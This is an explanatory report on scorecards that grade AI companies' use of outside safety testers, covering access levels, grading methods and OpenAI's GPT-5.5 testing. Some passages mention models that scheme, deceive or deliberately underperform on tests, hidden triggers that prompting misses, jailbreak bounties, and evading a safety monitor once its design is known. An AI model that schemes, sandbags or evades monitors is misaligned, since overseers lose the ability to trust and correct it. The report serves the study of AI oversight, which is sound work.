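# Scorecards that grade how AI companies use outside safety testers

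## What external testing is and who grades it

Before AI companies release their most capable models, they test them for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In external pre-deployment testing, people outside the company run safety tests on the model before its public release. Organisations that do this are called external evaluators. They include METR, which studies how far models can carry out AI research on their own, Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model schemes or deceives, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

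Since 2024, several groups have published scorecards that each grade AI companies on the same list of safety practices, including whether a company lets outsiders test its models. The main scorecards are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's risk management ratings, and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch.

### Why outsiders cannot check a company's own tests

A company usually reports its tests in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to include. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that a bad result may delay a launch, so the company has a reason to choose lenient test conditions or under-report what it finds, and that everyone else has to take the published figures on trust. The problem is worst in biology, where a company can withhold details on the ground that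 they would help an attacker. That may well be true, but readers still can't check the results without those details.

Even an honest company can get a falsely reassuring result. A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out (a process evaluators call "elicitation"). A reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

An external evaluator has no product launch at stake and brings its own methods. The Future of Life Institute records that, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used Apollo Research to look for deception, SecureBio for biology, and Irregular for hacking, as well as the American and British government institutes. But evaluators depend on the company for nearly everything they need, starting with the model. Two companies can both truthfully say that outsiders tested their models even if the testing was very different.

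### What makes one external test stronger than another

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits evaluators' access into what they can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have.

In the weakest arrangement, the evaluator gets no early access and has to test the model after launch, through the same filtered interface as any customer. Safeguards hide what the model can do without them, usage limits may keep the evaluator from running enough trials, and any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is already available to the public.

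With "black-box" access, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers before release. The company may let the evaluator switch off its filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. It may also supply a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who asks the ordinary version for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses, whereas the helpful-only version shows how much help the model could give. The public never gets the helpful-only version, but testing it matters because people find ways around refusals.

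"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings. The evaluator can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The evaluator may also see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it.

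"White-box" access lets an evaluator read and change the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works) and retrain it towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which researchers used such methods to find behaviour that prompting had missed. The evaluator can work on site or through a controlled interface, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights (the stored numbers that make up the model). When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

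From these pieces Charnock and colleagues build three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time before release | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and filters off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Substantial, including how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
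| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release that hangs on the test results |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it concretely, and the three levels are an attempt to do so. Charnock and colleagues concede that the Code can be read in other ways and that they could see only what companies had made public.

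Companies have given external evaluators less time than even the lowest level requires. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had a week or less. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute puts the longest continuous access at between two and three weeks, or at most 15 business days. With so little time, an evaluator mostly reuses existing tests and finds the obvious problems. With more time, it can build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. However, the company may keep changing the model during those weeks and release a version that the evaluator never saw.

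Knowing how a company tested its model helps an evaluator look where the company did not. The information shared can be as limited as a single assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full transcripts would let an evaluator judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testing was poor.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator may prompt a model for a month without finding a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and one who has white-box access for three days would barely have time to use it.

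Companies have reasons to limit outside testers' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, an evaluator could misuse or leak a helpful-only model, and someone who works for several companies may carry one firm's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and similar measures can address most of these risks, and that companies could provide AL2 today. Their conclusion is reasonable but not demonstrated, since much of their case rests on how other industries handle auditors.

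Payment and publication also affect a test's value, whatever the level of access. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to upset its clients, though a fee does not make a test worthless. Illinois's SB 315, which will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, lets the developer pay for the audit but bars it from tying the payment to the outcome.

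If an evaluator has no right to publish, only the company learns of an alarming finding. Many arrangements fall between no right to publish and full freedom to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic let evaluators of Claude Opus 4.7 publish independently after a review in which the company could remove material, and it published its own summary of what the UK institute found.

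### Testing the model and reviewing the company's work

Independent review, by contrast, is an outside check of the company's own safety evaluations and the conclusions the company drew from them.

Suppose a company asks its model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and the model gets 58 right. The company had set its danger line at 60, so it declares the model safe to release. An external tester would run a new test on the model, perhaps describing a failed laboratory experiment to see whether the model can find the mistake. An independent reviewer would instead check the company's work, asking whether the questions cover the hard steps or just textbook biology, whether the company marked the answers correctly, and why it set the line at 60. With a different hundred questions of the same kind, chance alone could easily move the score by five points, so 58 is weak evidence that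 the model is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes much the same distinction, calling the reviewer's job "confirmation" and the tester's job "robustness". Re-running the company's own questions counts as confirmation, since the test is still the company's. The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside experts help a company design its internal tests. This can greatly improve the tests, but it doesn't give the public a separate check on them.

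Either kind of check can miss what the other would catch. A reviewer who reads only the test design will not see a mistake made in running the test. A tester may find nothing alarming and leave the company's bad reasoning uncorrected, and the company could use it again on the next model.

### The three scorecards

The AI Safety Index has the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, began it in 2024 and now publishes it twice a year. Its staff gather system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports, and they survey each company. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in six domains, and the overall grade is the average. External testing falls under the Risk Assessment domain.

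SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, published its first ratings in October 2024. It bases them on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that the July 2025 edition scored 65 criteria from 0%, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100%, for an exemplary one. The ratings therefore mostly measure what a company has promised, so a firm could score well for pledging to use outside evaluators even if it then gave them only three days to test.

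AI Lab Watch is a website where Stein-Perlman assessed in technical detail what the leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks from AI. He also used it to track the safety research that companies publish. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, so it does not cover how companies have tested models since then. His companion site, AI Safety Claims, stopped two weeks earlier.

These scorecards share some of their material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators, and some of SaferAI's evidence, for the part of the Index on safety frameworks, though the Institute's own panel does the grading. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, and has had to add what companies published after updates to that record stopped. Where the scorecards agree, it may be partly because they are based on the same material.

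The scorecards also rely on companies' own claims, which is the problem that external testing is meant to solve. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify these claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The Index dates below come from the list of editions on the website of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the December 2025 grades come from the page for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The table also includes a SaferAI paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025), which scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria.

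| Date | Scorecard | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | SaferAI | First ratings |
| November 2024 | AI Safety Index | First edition, six companies |
| July 2025 | AI Safety Index | Second edition (Summer 2025) |
| July 2025 | SaferAI | Second ratings; highest score 35%, for Anthropic |
| September 2025 | AI Lab Watch | Last update; no maintenance since |
| December 2025 | AI Safety Index | Third edition (Winter 2025), eight companies; highest grade C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI |
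| December 2025 | SaferAI | Paper scoring twelve frameworks |
| July 2026 | SaferAI | Latest update of the ratings |
| July 2026 | AI Safety Index | Fourth and latest edition (Summer 2026), nine companies; Anthropic again first with a C+ |

### Race to the top and convergence

The Future of Life Institute hopes for a "race to the top", in which each company improves its safety practice to avoid looking worse than its rivals. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave the same reason for a scorecard that predates the Index. That scorecard compared company policies with 42 recommended practices and found that no company met more than 82% of them.

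The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows how scorecards are supposed to put pressure on companies. It listed fairly easy steps each company could take to raise its next score, and it advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Press coverage adds to the pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

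Convergence means that companies' practices become more similar, and it can happen at a high standard or a low one. If every company gave one evaluator one week with a filtered model, their practices would have converged completely, but the testing would still be poor. Copying the leaders would not be enough to meet the criteria either, at least for safety frameworks. Stelling calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score only 51%, although that is almost three times the median.

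Three questions about the scorecards are in dispute:

- Do the grades measure how good the external testing was, or mainly how much of it a company reports?
- Have companies' practices become more alike since 2024, and if so, at what standard?
- Does being ranked make companies improve, or do the improvements come from new laws and other pressures that would have been there anyway?

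## Three views of what public grades achieve

People who give, study and receive the grades disagree about what the grades achieve. Some expect them to start a race to the top. Others think companies earn good grades mainly by publishing a lot and keeping control of their models, whether or not those models are safer. Still others think competition will erode any voluntary practice, even one that scores well, and that only law can preserve it. Some people combine these views. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for both the race to the top and binding law.

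### Grades can start a race to the top

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, argued in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) that such an index could highlight good practices and "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". A company might adopt them because it fears looking worse than a rival, or simply because the rival has shown how to do it.

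SaferAI's work relies more on companies copying each other, and the leading practices that Stelling identified give them something specific to copy. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans" and that doing so was a big step for many of them, though many plans were still far from adequate. Between SaferAI's first two sets of ratings, Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had started with twice Meta's score.

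Tegmark points to the companies' growing interest in the Index. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that four of the five American companies were answering the Institute's survey by December 2025, and that Tegmark cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Sabina Nong, who leads the Institute's evidence-gathering, told Scripps News in an interview carried by WKBW that more companies were adopting state-of-the-art practices. In July 2026 Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". However, five companies answered the survey in both editions, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

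For a grade to change how a company tests its models, several things have to go right in turn.

The panel has to base the grade on something the company can change, and the company has to know what that is. In December 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute told xAI to allow more pre-deployment testing than it had for Grok 4, and told Google DeepMind not to hand-pick and pay its external evaluators. But reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, so xAI could not have worked out how much giving testers another two weeks would raise its grade.

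Journalists then have to report the grade in enough detail for readers to know which practice was poor. Getting coverage has not been hard. TIME, IEEE Spectrum, Fortune and CNBC all wrote about the first edition within one week of December 2024. Detailed coverage has been harder to get, because a letter grade makes a better headline than an account of who tested what. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers, but OpenAI's overall grade slipped from C+ to C after its score fell by 0.03 points. Axios reported the C and did not mention the testers.

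The coverage also has to worry someone who has power over the company:

- **Staff** can argue for better testing from inside, or leave. This works if managers are afraid of losing them.
- **Customers** can ask for evidence before they buy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advised corporate buyers to request independent test results where they exist, and an explanation of any change to a company's safety commitments. A buyer must be able to switch suppliers, and must care about the same dangers as the graders. A bank choosing a model probably worries more about leaked customer data than about engineered viruses.
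- **Investors** have to expect a low grade to cost the company money, through lawsuits, lost contracts or new regulation.
- **Legislators** have to be willing to act on poor grades, or at least look as if they might.

Finally, the company has to decide that a better grade is worth the effort and delay, and the easiest way to raise the grade has to be a real improvement. Sharing more about a whistleblower policy takes little work and delays no product, while a month of external testing can hold up a launch. If grades do start a race to the top, we should therefore expect companies to improve their documents first and give testers more time last.

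Some of this could happen without any press coverage. The 2026 survey sent to the companies included six questions about external pre-deployment testing, and someone at each company that answered had to find out, for example, what ties the company had to its evaluators. Tegmark's remark about internal discussions referred to the survey and is plausible, but he has an interest in believing it, and the Axios report gives no example of such a discussion.

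Companies have mostly ignored their grades in public. When TIME asked about the first edition in December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond. A year later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other six companies did not immediately respond. Google DeepMind had given a fuller answer to SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, saying they did not take all its safety efforts into account.

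In these replies, no company named a practice it would change. This is only weak evidence against the race-to-the-top view, because a company that planned to improve would have little reason to draw attention to a bad grade.

### Companies can earn grades by publishing more

Much of the argument for this view comes from the Future of Life Institute itself. In the 2026 edition, the Institute says that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. Suppose two companies each give an evaluator three weeks with a helpful-only model, and only one of them publishes an account of it. The panel has evidence of good testing only at the company that published, so it will probably grade the two differently.

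The choice of indicators has a similar effect. The Institute picks practices on which it can find meaningful evidence, so the Index leaves out spending to protect model weights from theft, which companies rarely disclose. The Institute also concedes that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. A company that wanted a better grade might reasonably focus on what the panel can see.

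One reviewer in 2026 complained that the industry defines dangerous capabilities too narrowly and does not discuss how it chooses which risks to test. The Institute links this to "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A published ranking could make this marketing problem worse, because readers may notice a company's rank and overlook its grade. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, which is a mediocre grade. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) calls Anthropic the safest AI company in the world before discussing the panel's criticism of its military work.

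The grades also depend on whose idea of safety the panel applies. Axios noted that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. A different panel might have given less weight to plans for controlling superintelligence and more to privacy, for example.

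The French company Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work such as its own. Mistral's models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The company argued that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy a model and can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting "a handful of companies" decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and presented open models, which outsiders can scrutinise, as the check on that power.

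The objection has some merit. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters, watch for misuse and report both to the graders. An open-weight developer leaves much of that work to its customers, but the Index grades the developer. Open weights also let any researcher study a model's inner workings, which is the deepest access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

But researchers usually get that access only after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights and anyone who has downloaded them can try to remove the safeguards, so testing before release is more important for an open model. Open weights also don't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework and did not answer the survey.

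Tegmark and Nong cautioned Krishan against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed models. They pointed out that xAI, which Krishan counts as a closed developer, scored almost as badly as DeepSeek, an open one. Tegmark would not guess whether the top three companies do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest. Nine companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

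A newer tracker, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, tests how models behave, so a company can't improve its results by publishing more. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. That suggests their developers' low grades are not due only to the Index's method.

Chinese companies have a related grievance, which the Future of Life Institute raised for them in July 2025. It said that the Index scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China relies less on self-governance because it already regulates advanced AI. The Institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. The summary may help them interpret a missing document, but they can't learn from it what testing the company did.

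Disclosure has some value in itself. A test can't reassure people outside the company if they don't know about it, and other researchers can criticise a published method. Someone who holds this view can accept this and still deny that a B means safer models than a D.

### Competition can undo voluntary promises

A company that delays a launch by four weeks so that outsiders can finish their tests may get a better grade, but it may also permanently lose customers to a rival that launches on schedule. Every company might prefer that all of them wait, but none wants to wait alone. Tegmark told Kulp that companies have an incentive to rush out products before their competitors "even if they have the best intentions".

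People involved in the Index have argued this from the start. When the Future of Life Institute announced the first edition, it warned that competitive pressure was encouraging companies to ignore or sidestep questions about risk. Tegan Maharaj, who has served on all four panels, told TIME at the time that good intentions can easily mislead people "if nobody's holding you accountable".

The strongest evidence for this view is the companies' retreat from their promises to pause. Nong told Krishan that Anthropic had once promised to pause unilaterally if its models crossed certain thresholds. Under its newest policy, it will consider a pause only if its competitors do the same. The 2026 panel found that OpenAI had also allowed itself to adjust its requirements based on what rivals do, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had backed away from earlier pause commitments. The panel concluded that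 such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom".

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Institute was unimpressed because these pauses would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on terms everyone could verify. Nobody had committed to going first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause.

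Anthropic's retreat on policy barely affected its grade. Its overall score fell from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, although one reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Still, a pause is about the biggest sacrifice an AI company can promise. Giving an evaluator three weeks with a model is a much smaller one, and companies may keep doing it long after they have given up on pausing. Laws can also fail. The panel wants binding rules and external verification, but it warned that new laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and companies can't treat them as box-ticking.

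### Why some graders also want binding law

The web page for the July 2025 edition has a video of Tegmark discussing the importance of a race to the top. Further down the page, he says that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that legally binding standards are the only solution. In a December 2025 interview on the digital newsstand Magzter, he said that the lack of regulation had put AI companies in "a race to the bottom". Nong, who had welcomed the spread of good practices in December 2025, told Krishan in July 2026 that corporate self-governance was "just in itself inadequate".

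These positions are compatible if grades only get companies to adopt practices that require little sacrifice. Fear of a bad grade might get a company to publish a policy or hire one more evaluator, but not to give up a lead over its rivals. Law could require the more demanding practices of every company at once, so that none falls behind by complying. Tegmark told Kulp that he wants something like "an FDA for AI", under which a company would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. Scorecards could still compare how far each company goes beyond the legal minimum.

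Grades can also help bring about the law by showing legislators where voluntary practice falls short. But a company with a good grade could cite it as proof that regulation is unnecessary, and an organisation that campaigns for regulation can use bad grades to support its case. Anyone who holds both views can count each improvement as a success for the grades and each retreat as an argument for law, so it helps to ask what each view predicts.

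### What each view predicts

The views answer the three disputed questions differently. The last question is the hardest to settle, because the Index's indicators overlap with what new laws require. For the 2026 edition, the Institute gave its reviewers a guide to the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A company that improves on an overlapping indicator may be responding to the grade, the law or both.

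| Question | If grades start a race to the top | If grades mainly track disclosure and business model | If only binding rules will hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the grades measure how good external testing was? | Yes, well enough that giving testers more time and access raises a company's grade | No. A company can raise its grade by reporting more about the same tests | They may, but an accurate grade won't stop a company from cutting its testing to keep up with a rival |
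| Have companies' practices become more alike, and at what standard? | Yes, at a rising standard, as weaker companies copy the leaders | Their documents have become more alike, while the testing behind them still differs | Yes, at a low standard, as leaders drop costly practices that rivals don't share |
| What makes companies improve? | Grades do. Companies fix what the graders criticised, even where no law requires it | Grades do, but they mostly change what companies publish | Laws do. Improvements cluster around legal deadlines, and voluntary ones disappear when they become expensive |

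## How the Future of Life Institute grades external testing

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade external testing together with five related practices, giving each company a single letter for all six. That letter counts for a sixth of the company's overall grade, so readers can't tell from the overall grade what the reviewers thought of the company's outside testers.

### From evidence to a letter grade

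For the July 2026 edition, the Institute sorted 37 indicators into six domains. In Risk Assessment, the domain that includes external testing, the Institute counts only what a company has done to look for dangers in its current flagship model. A promise to use outside testers next time does not count here, although it may help under Safety Frameworks.

Staff preferred companies' own documents to second-hand reports, and used investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies had not disclosed. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the panel did not consider GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June.

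On 20 April the Institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they rarely disclose. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing and seven are about external testing. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, under Information Sharing, so a company that ignores it can lose marks on that indicator and also leaves the panel with less evidence for grading the others.

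The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with a column for each company. The sheets also give each indicator's definition, the reason for including it and the relevant laws. For external testing, these include the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for qualified independent evaluators unless, for example, a company cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The Code lists a model's activations among its examples of adequate access, but none of the nine companies reported giving an evaluator access to them. The sheets also cover laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The Institute told reviewers to treat all this as background, so one reviewer could hold a company to the Code while another ignored it.

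Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B down to 0 for an F. A plus or minus shifts the number by about 0.3.

The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each of six domains, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. For example, if three reviewers grade a company's risk assessment as C, C+ and B-, which are worth 2.0, 2.3 and 2.7, the company scores 2.33 in that domain, or a C+. Judging by the published results, a company gets a letter once its score reaches that letter's value. OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

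The Institute keeps each reviewer's grade confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ came from reviewers who agreed or from one who gave a B+ and another who gave a D+.

### The three indicators on outside checks

Half of the Risk Assessment indicators concern outsiders. The rest concern a company's internal work: which dangers it tests for, how hard it tries to bring out the model's abilities, and whether it runs trials to see if the model makes people better able to cause harm.

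One of these is independent review of the company's own tests. The Institute asks who the outside experts were, which data and logs they saw, whether they could repeat or extend the tests, and whether their findings were published unredacted.

The entry under independent review is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, so this indicator can't explain any difference between their grades. A reviewer who gives it more weight lowers all nine grades together.

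From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require audits that check whether developers have met the law's requirements on safety frameworks. An auditor could find that a company followed its framework without judging whether its biology tests were any good.

Another indicator is pre-deployment external testing. The Institute asks reviewers to judge how comprehensive the testing was, how deep the evaluators' access was and how much autonomy they had.

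The remaining indicator is bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find ways to make its model misbehave. The Institute is mainly interested in weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) rather than ordinary software flaws. OpenAI ran a bounty for GPT-5.5 from 23 April to 22 June 2026. It offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak that could get the model to answer every one of five biology questions, with smaller rewards for partial success. Participants had to apply or be invited, and had to keep their findings confidential.

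The EU's Code treats bug bounties as a way of monitoring a model after release. Bounties can help a company repair its safeguards, but a jailbreak found after launch can't inform the decision to launch. A reviewer may still credit a company's bounty in the same letter grade that covers pre-release testing.

### Four dimensions of independence

An outside evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways and not in others. The Institute names four dimensions of independence: institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy, access autonomy and publication freedom. It does not define them individually, but the evidence it collects suggests what each covers.

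Institutional affiliation concerns whether the evaluator belongs to the company or depends on it, for example through funding. Methodological autonomy means the evaluator decides what to test and how, instead of running the company's list of tests. Access autonomy means the evaluator can use the model as the tests require, for long enough and without hitting a limit partway through. Publication freedom means the evaluator can publish its findings, including those the company dislikes.

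The Future of Life Institute gives no rule for weighing one dimension of independence against another, so each reviewer has to decide. For example, a reviewer might have to judge whether a government agency that takes no money from a company but keeps its findings secret is more independent than a paid contractor with the right to publish everything.

### What each letter requires

Reviewers also get a short scale for the whole Risk Assessment domain. The middle column below quotes the Institute on outside checks, and the last column summarises its other requirements.

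| Grade | Outside checks | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | "independent review", which has to be strong | Comprehensive tests at the state of the art, which others can reproduce; no potential for serious harm |
| B | "limited external review" | Robust tests that bring out the model's abilities well; good control of serious harms |
| C | "little external input" | Partial tests of uneven quality; control of most serious harms |
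| D | "no external review" | Fragmented and weak tests; poor control of serious harms |
| F | Nothing specific | No credible assessment; no control of serious harm |

The Institute intends these as absolute standards. Reviewers are supposed to judge each company against the scale, not against its rivals, so in principle every company could get an A.

The scale has no separate line for pre-deployment testing. Its terms "external review" and "external input" could mean new tests by outsiders, a check of the company's own tests, or both. If an A requires independent review as the Institute defines it elsewhere in the same sheet, no company could have earned an A in 2026, no matter how many outsiders tested its model.

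Each letter grade also combines several requirements, and a company can meet some without meeting others. For example, a company might let six outside groups test its model but run patchy tests of its own. Under the scale, the outside testing would earn a B or better and the internal testing a C, so the reviewer would have to settle on a grade in between.

### What the survey asks about external testing

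Companies answer the questions below about their most capable public model. The Institute added the question about ties in 2026. The published survey now has seven questions, but its heading still gives the number as six.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Did the company commission independent organisations, with no financial or governance ties to it, to test the model for dangers before release? | No; yes, naming each organisation and the risks it covered |
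| Ties (new) | How independent is each of these organisations from the company? | All that apply, covering financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency, with room to explain |
| Technical access | What was the highest level that any evaluator had? | The ordinary interface with filters; filters off; a helpful-only or base model without filters; fine-tuning without safety checks; direct access to read and change activations or weights |
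| Time | What was the longest continuous access that any evaluator had? | Less than one week; more than one, two, three or five weeks |
| Publication | What arrangements applied to the findings? | Evaluators publish after release without approval; evaluators publish after company review; the company commits in advance to print an independent report unredacted; the company publishes a report after review; the company writes its own summary; findings stay internal; other |
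| Volume | How far did the company limit evaluators' use of the model? | No limits; higher limits than the public's; the same limits as paying users; lower limits |
| Records | Does the company keep evaluators' prompts and the model's answers? | Yes; no; other |

A base model, in the question on technical access, is a model before the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant.

The answers on technical access follow much the same scale that Charnock and colleagues describe. The lowest three are forms of black-box access, fine-tuning is grey-box, and direct access to the activations is white-box. A reader who knows the scale can quickly place a company on it, which is harder to do from a system card.

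The questions on access and time cover only the deepest access and the longest testing period that a company gave any evaluator. Suppose a company gives one evaluator a helpful-only model for three days and another a filtered model for four weeks. It can truthfully report helpful-only access and more than three weeks of testing, although no evaluator had both. A company that gave six evaluators a helpful-only model for four weeks would choose the same answers.

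The survey barely covers methodological autonomy, since none of its seven questions is about who chose the tests. The question about records comes closest, because a company that stores an evaluator's prompts can learn the evaluator's private test questions and later train a model to do well on them. Under the EU's Code, companies should not store or analyse this material without the evaluator's express permission.

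The older question about commissioning counts an organisation as independent only if it has no financial or governance ties to the company. A company that had paid its testers could either answer no and leave out real tests, or answer yes and stretch the definition. To avoid this problem, the Institute now uses the new question to try to record all external testing and consider the ties separately.

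It distinguishes three kinds of tie between a company and its evaluator. A financial tie could be a fee or a shareholding. A governance tie might be a shared board member. An evaluator has a material commercial dependency if, for instance, it would struggle to survive without the company's business. A consulting fee that matters little to a large firm may be enough to keep a small nonprofit running.

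A separate part of the survey, on models that companies use internally, also asks whether external tests finished before or after many teams inside the company had begun using the model for normal work.

### OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5

OpenAI answered all of these questions, which makes GPT-5.5 the most detailed example. The company named eight outside organisations, including FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models.

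The table shows what each organisation did and which ties OpenAI ruled out. A dash means OpenAI did not list the organisation as free of that kind of tie, which does not prove that the tie exists.

| Organisation | Work on GPT-5.5 | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
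| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Early access, but no direct evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance on tests | – | Yes | – |
| SecureBio | Biology | – | Yes | – |
| Irregular | Hacking | – | Yes | – |
| Gray Swan | Universal jailbreaks | – | – | – |
| FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks | – | – | – |

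OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies as free of all three kinds of tie, but METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI says METR was short of capacity and gave priority to a longer joint project, in which it regularly assesses AI research abilities and the risk of losing control of a model. By OpenAI's description, neither government body tested for deception, so the main outside evidence on whether GPT-5.5 schemes came from Apollo Research, which OpenAI did not list as free of financial ties.

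OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, and some decline. It also gives them free access to its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive because the testers use that access mainly for the evaluations. It says payment never depends on the results.

The testers worked with early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and with the final launch candidates. OpenAI reported that the most access it gave was to a helpful-only or base model without filters. It also let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, if they needed to. No evaluator could fine-tune the model or look at its activations.

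The UK institute got more information than the others. OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, the design of the system that monitors users' requests, the policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. OpenAI says this helped the institute find weaknesses more easily, which seems likely because an evaluator who knows what a monitor looks for can try to evade it straight away instead of guessing.

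The longest access any evaluator had was two to three weeks, but the Institute does not specify in its entry which evaluator this was or how long the others had. OpenAI gave evaluators higher usage limits than the public. It also offered to keep no record of their prompts on request, where technically feasible.

On publication, OpenAI chose five of the seven possible answers, including both the freest and the most restrictive. Its explanations matter more than the boxes it ticked:

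- Evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. Anything they learned before the release stays under a confidentiality agreement.
- They may publish about the pre-release period after OpenAI has reviewed the text. METR, the UK institute and SecureBio have all published work independently, and METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.
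- OpenAI prints excerpts from some evaluators' reports in its system cards and has the final say over what goes in.
- In other cases OpenAI writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release, to check the facts.
- Some findings stay internal. OpenAI says that some evaluators prefer this, including the two government bodies for some of their work.

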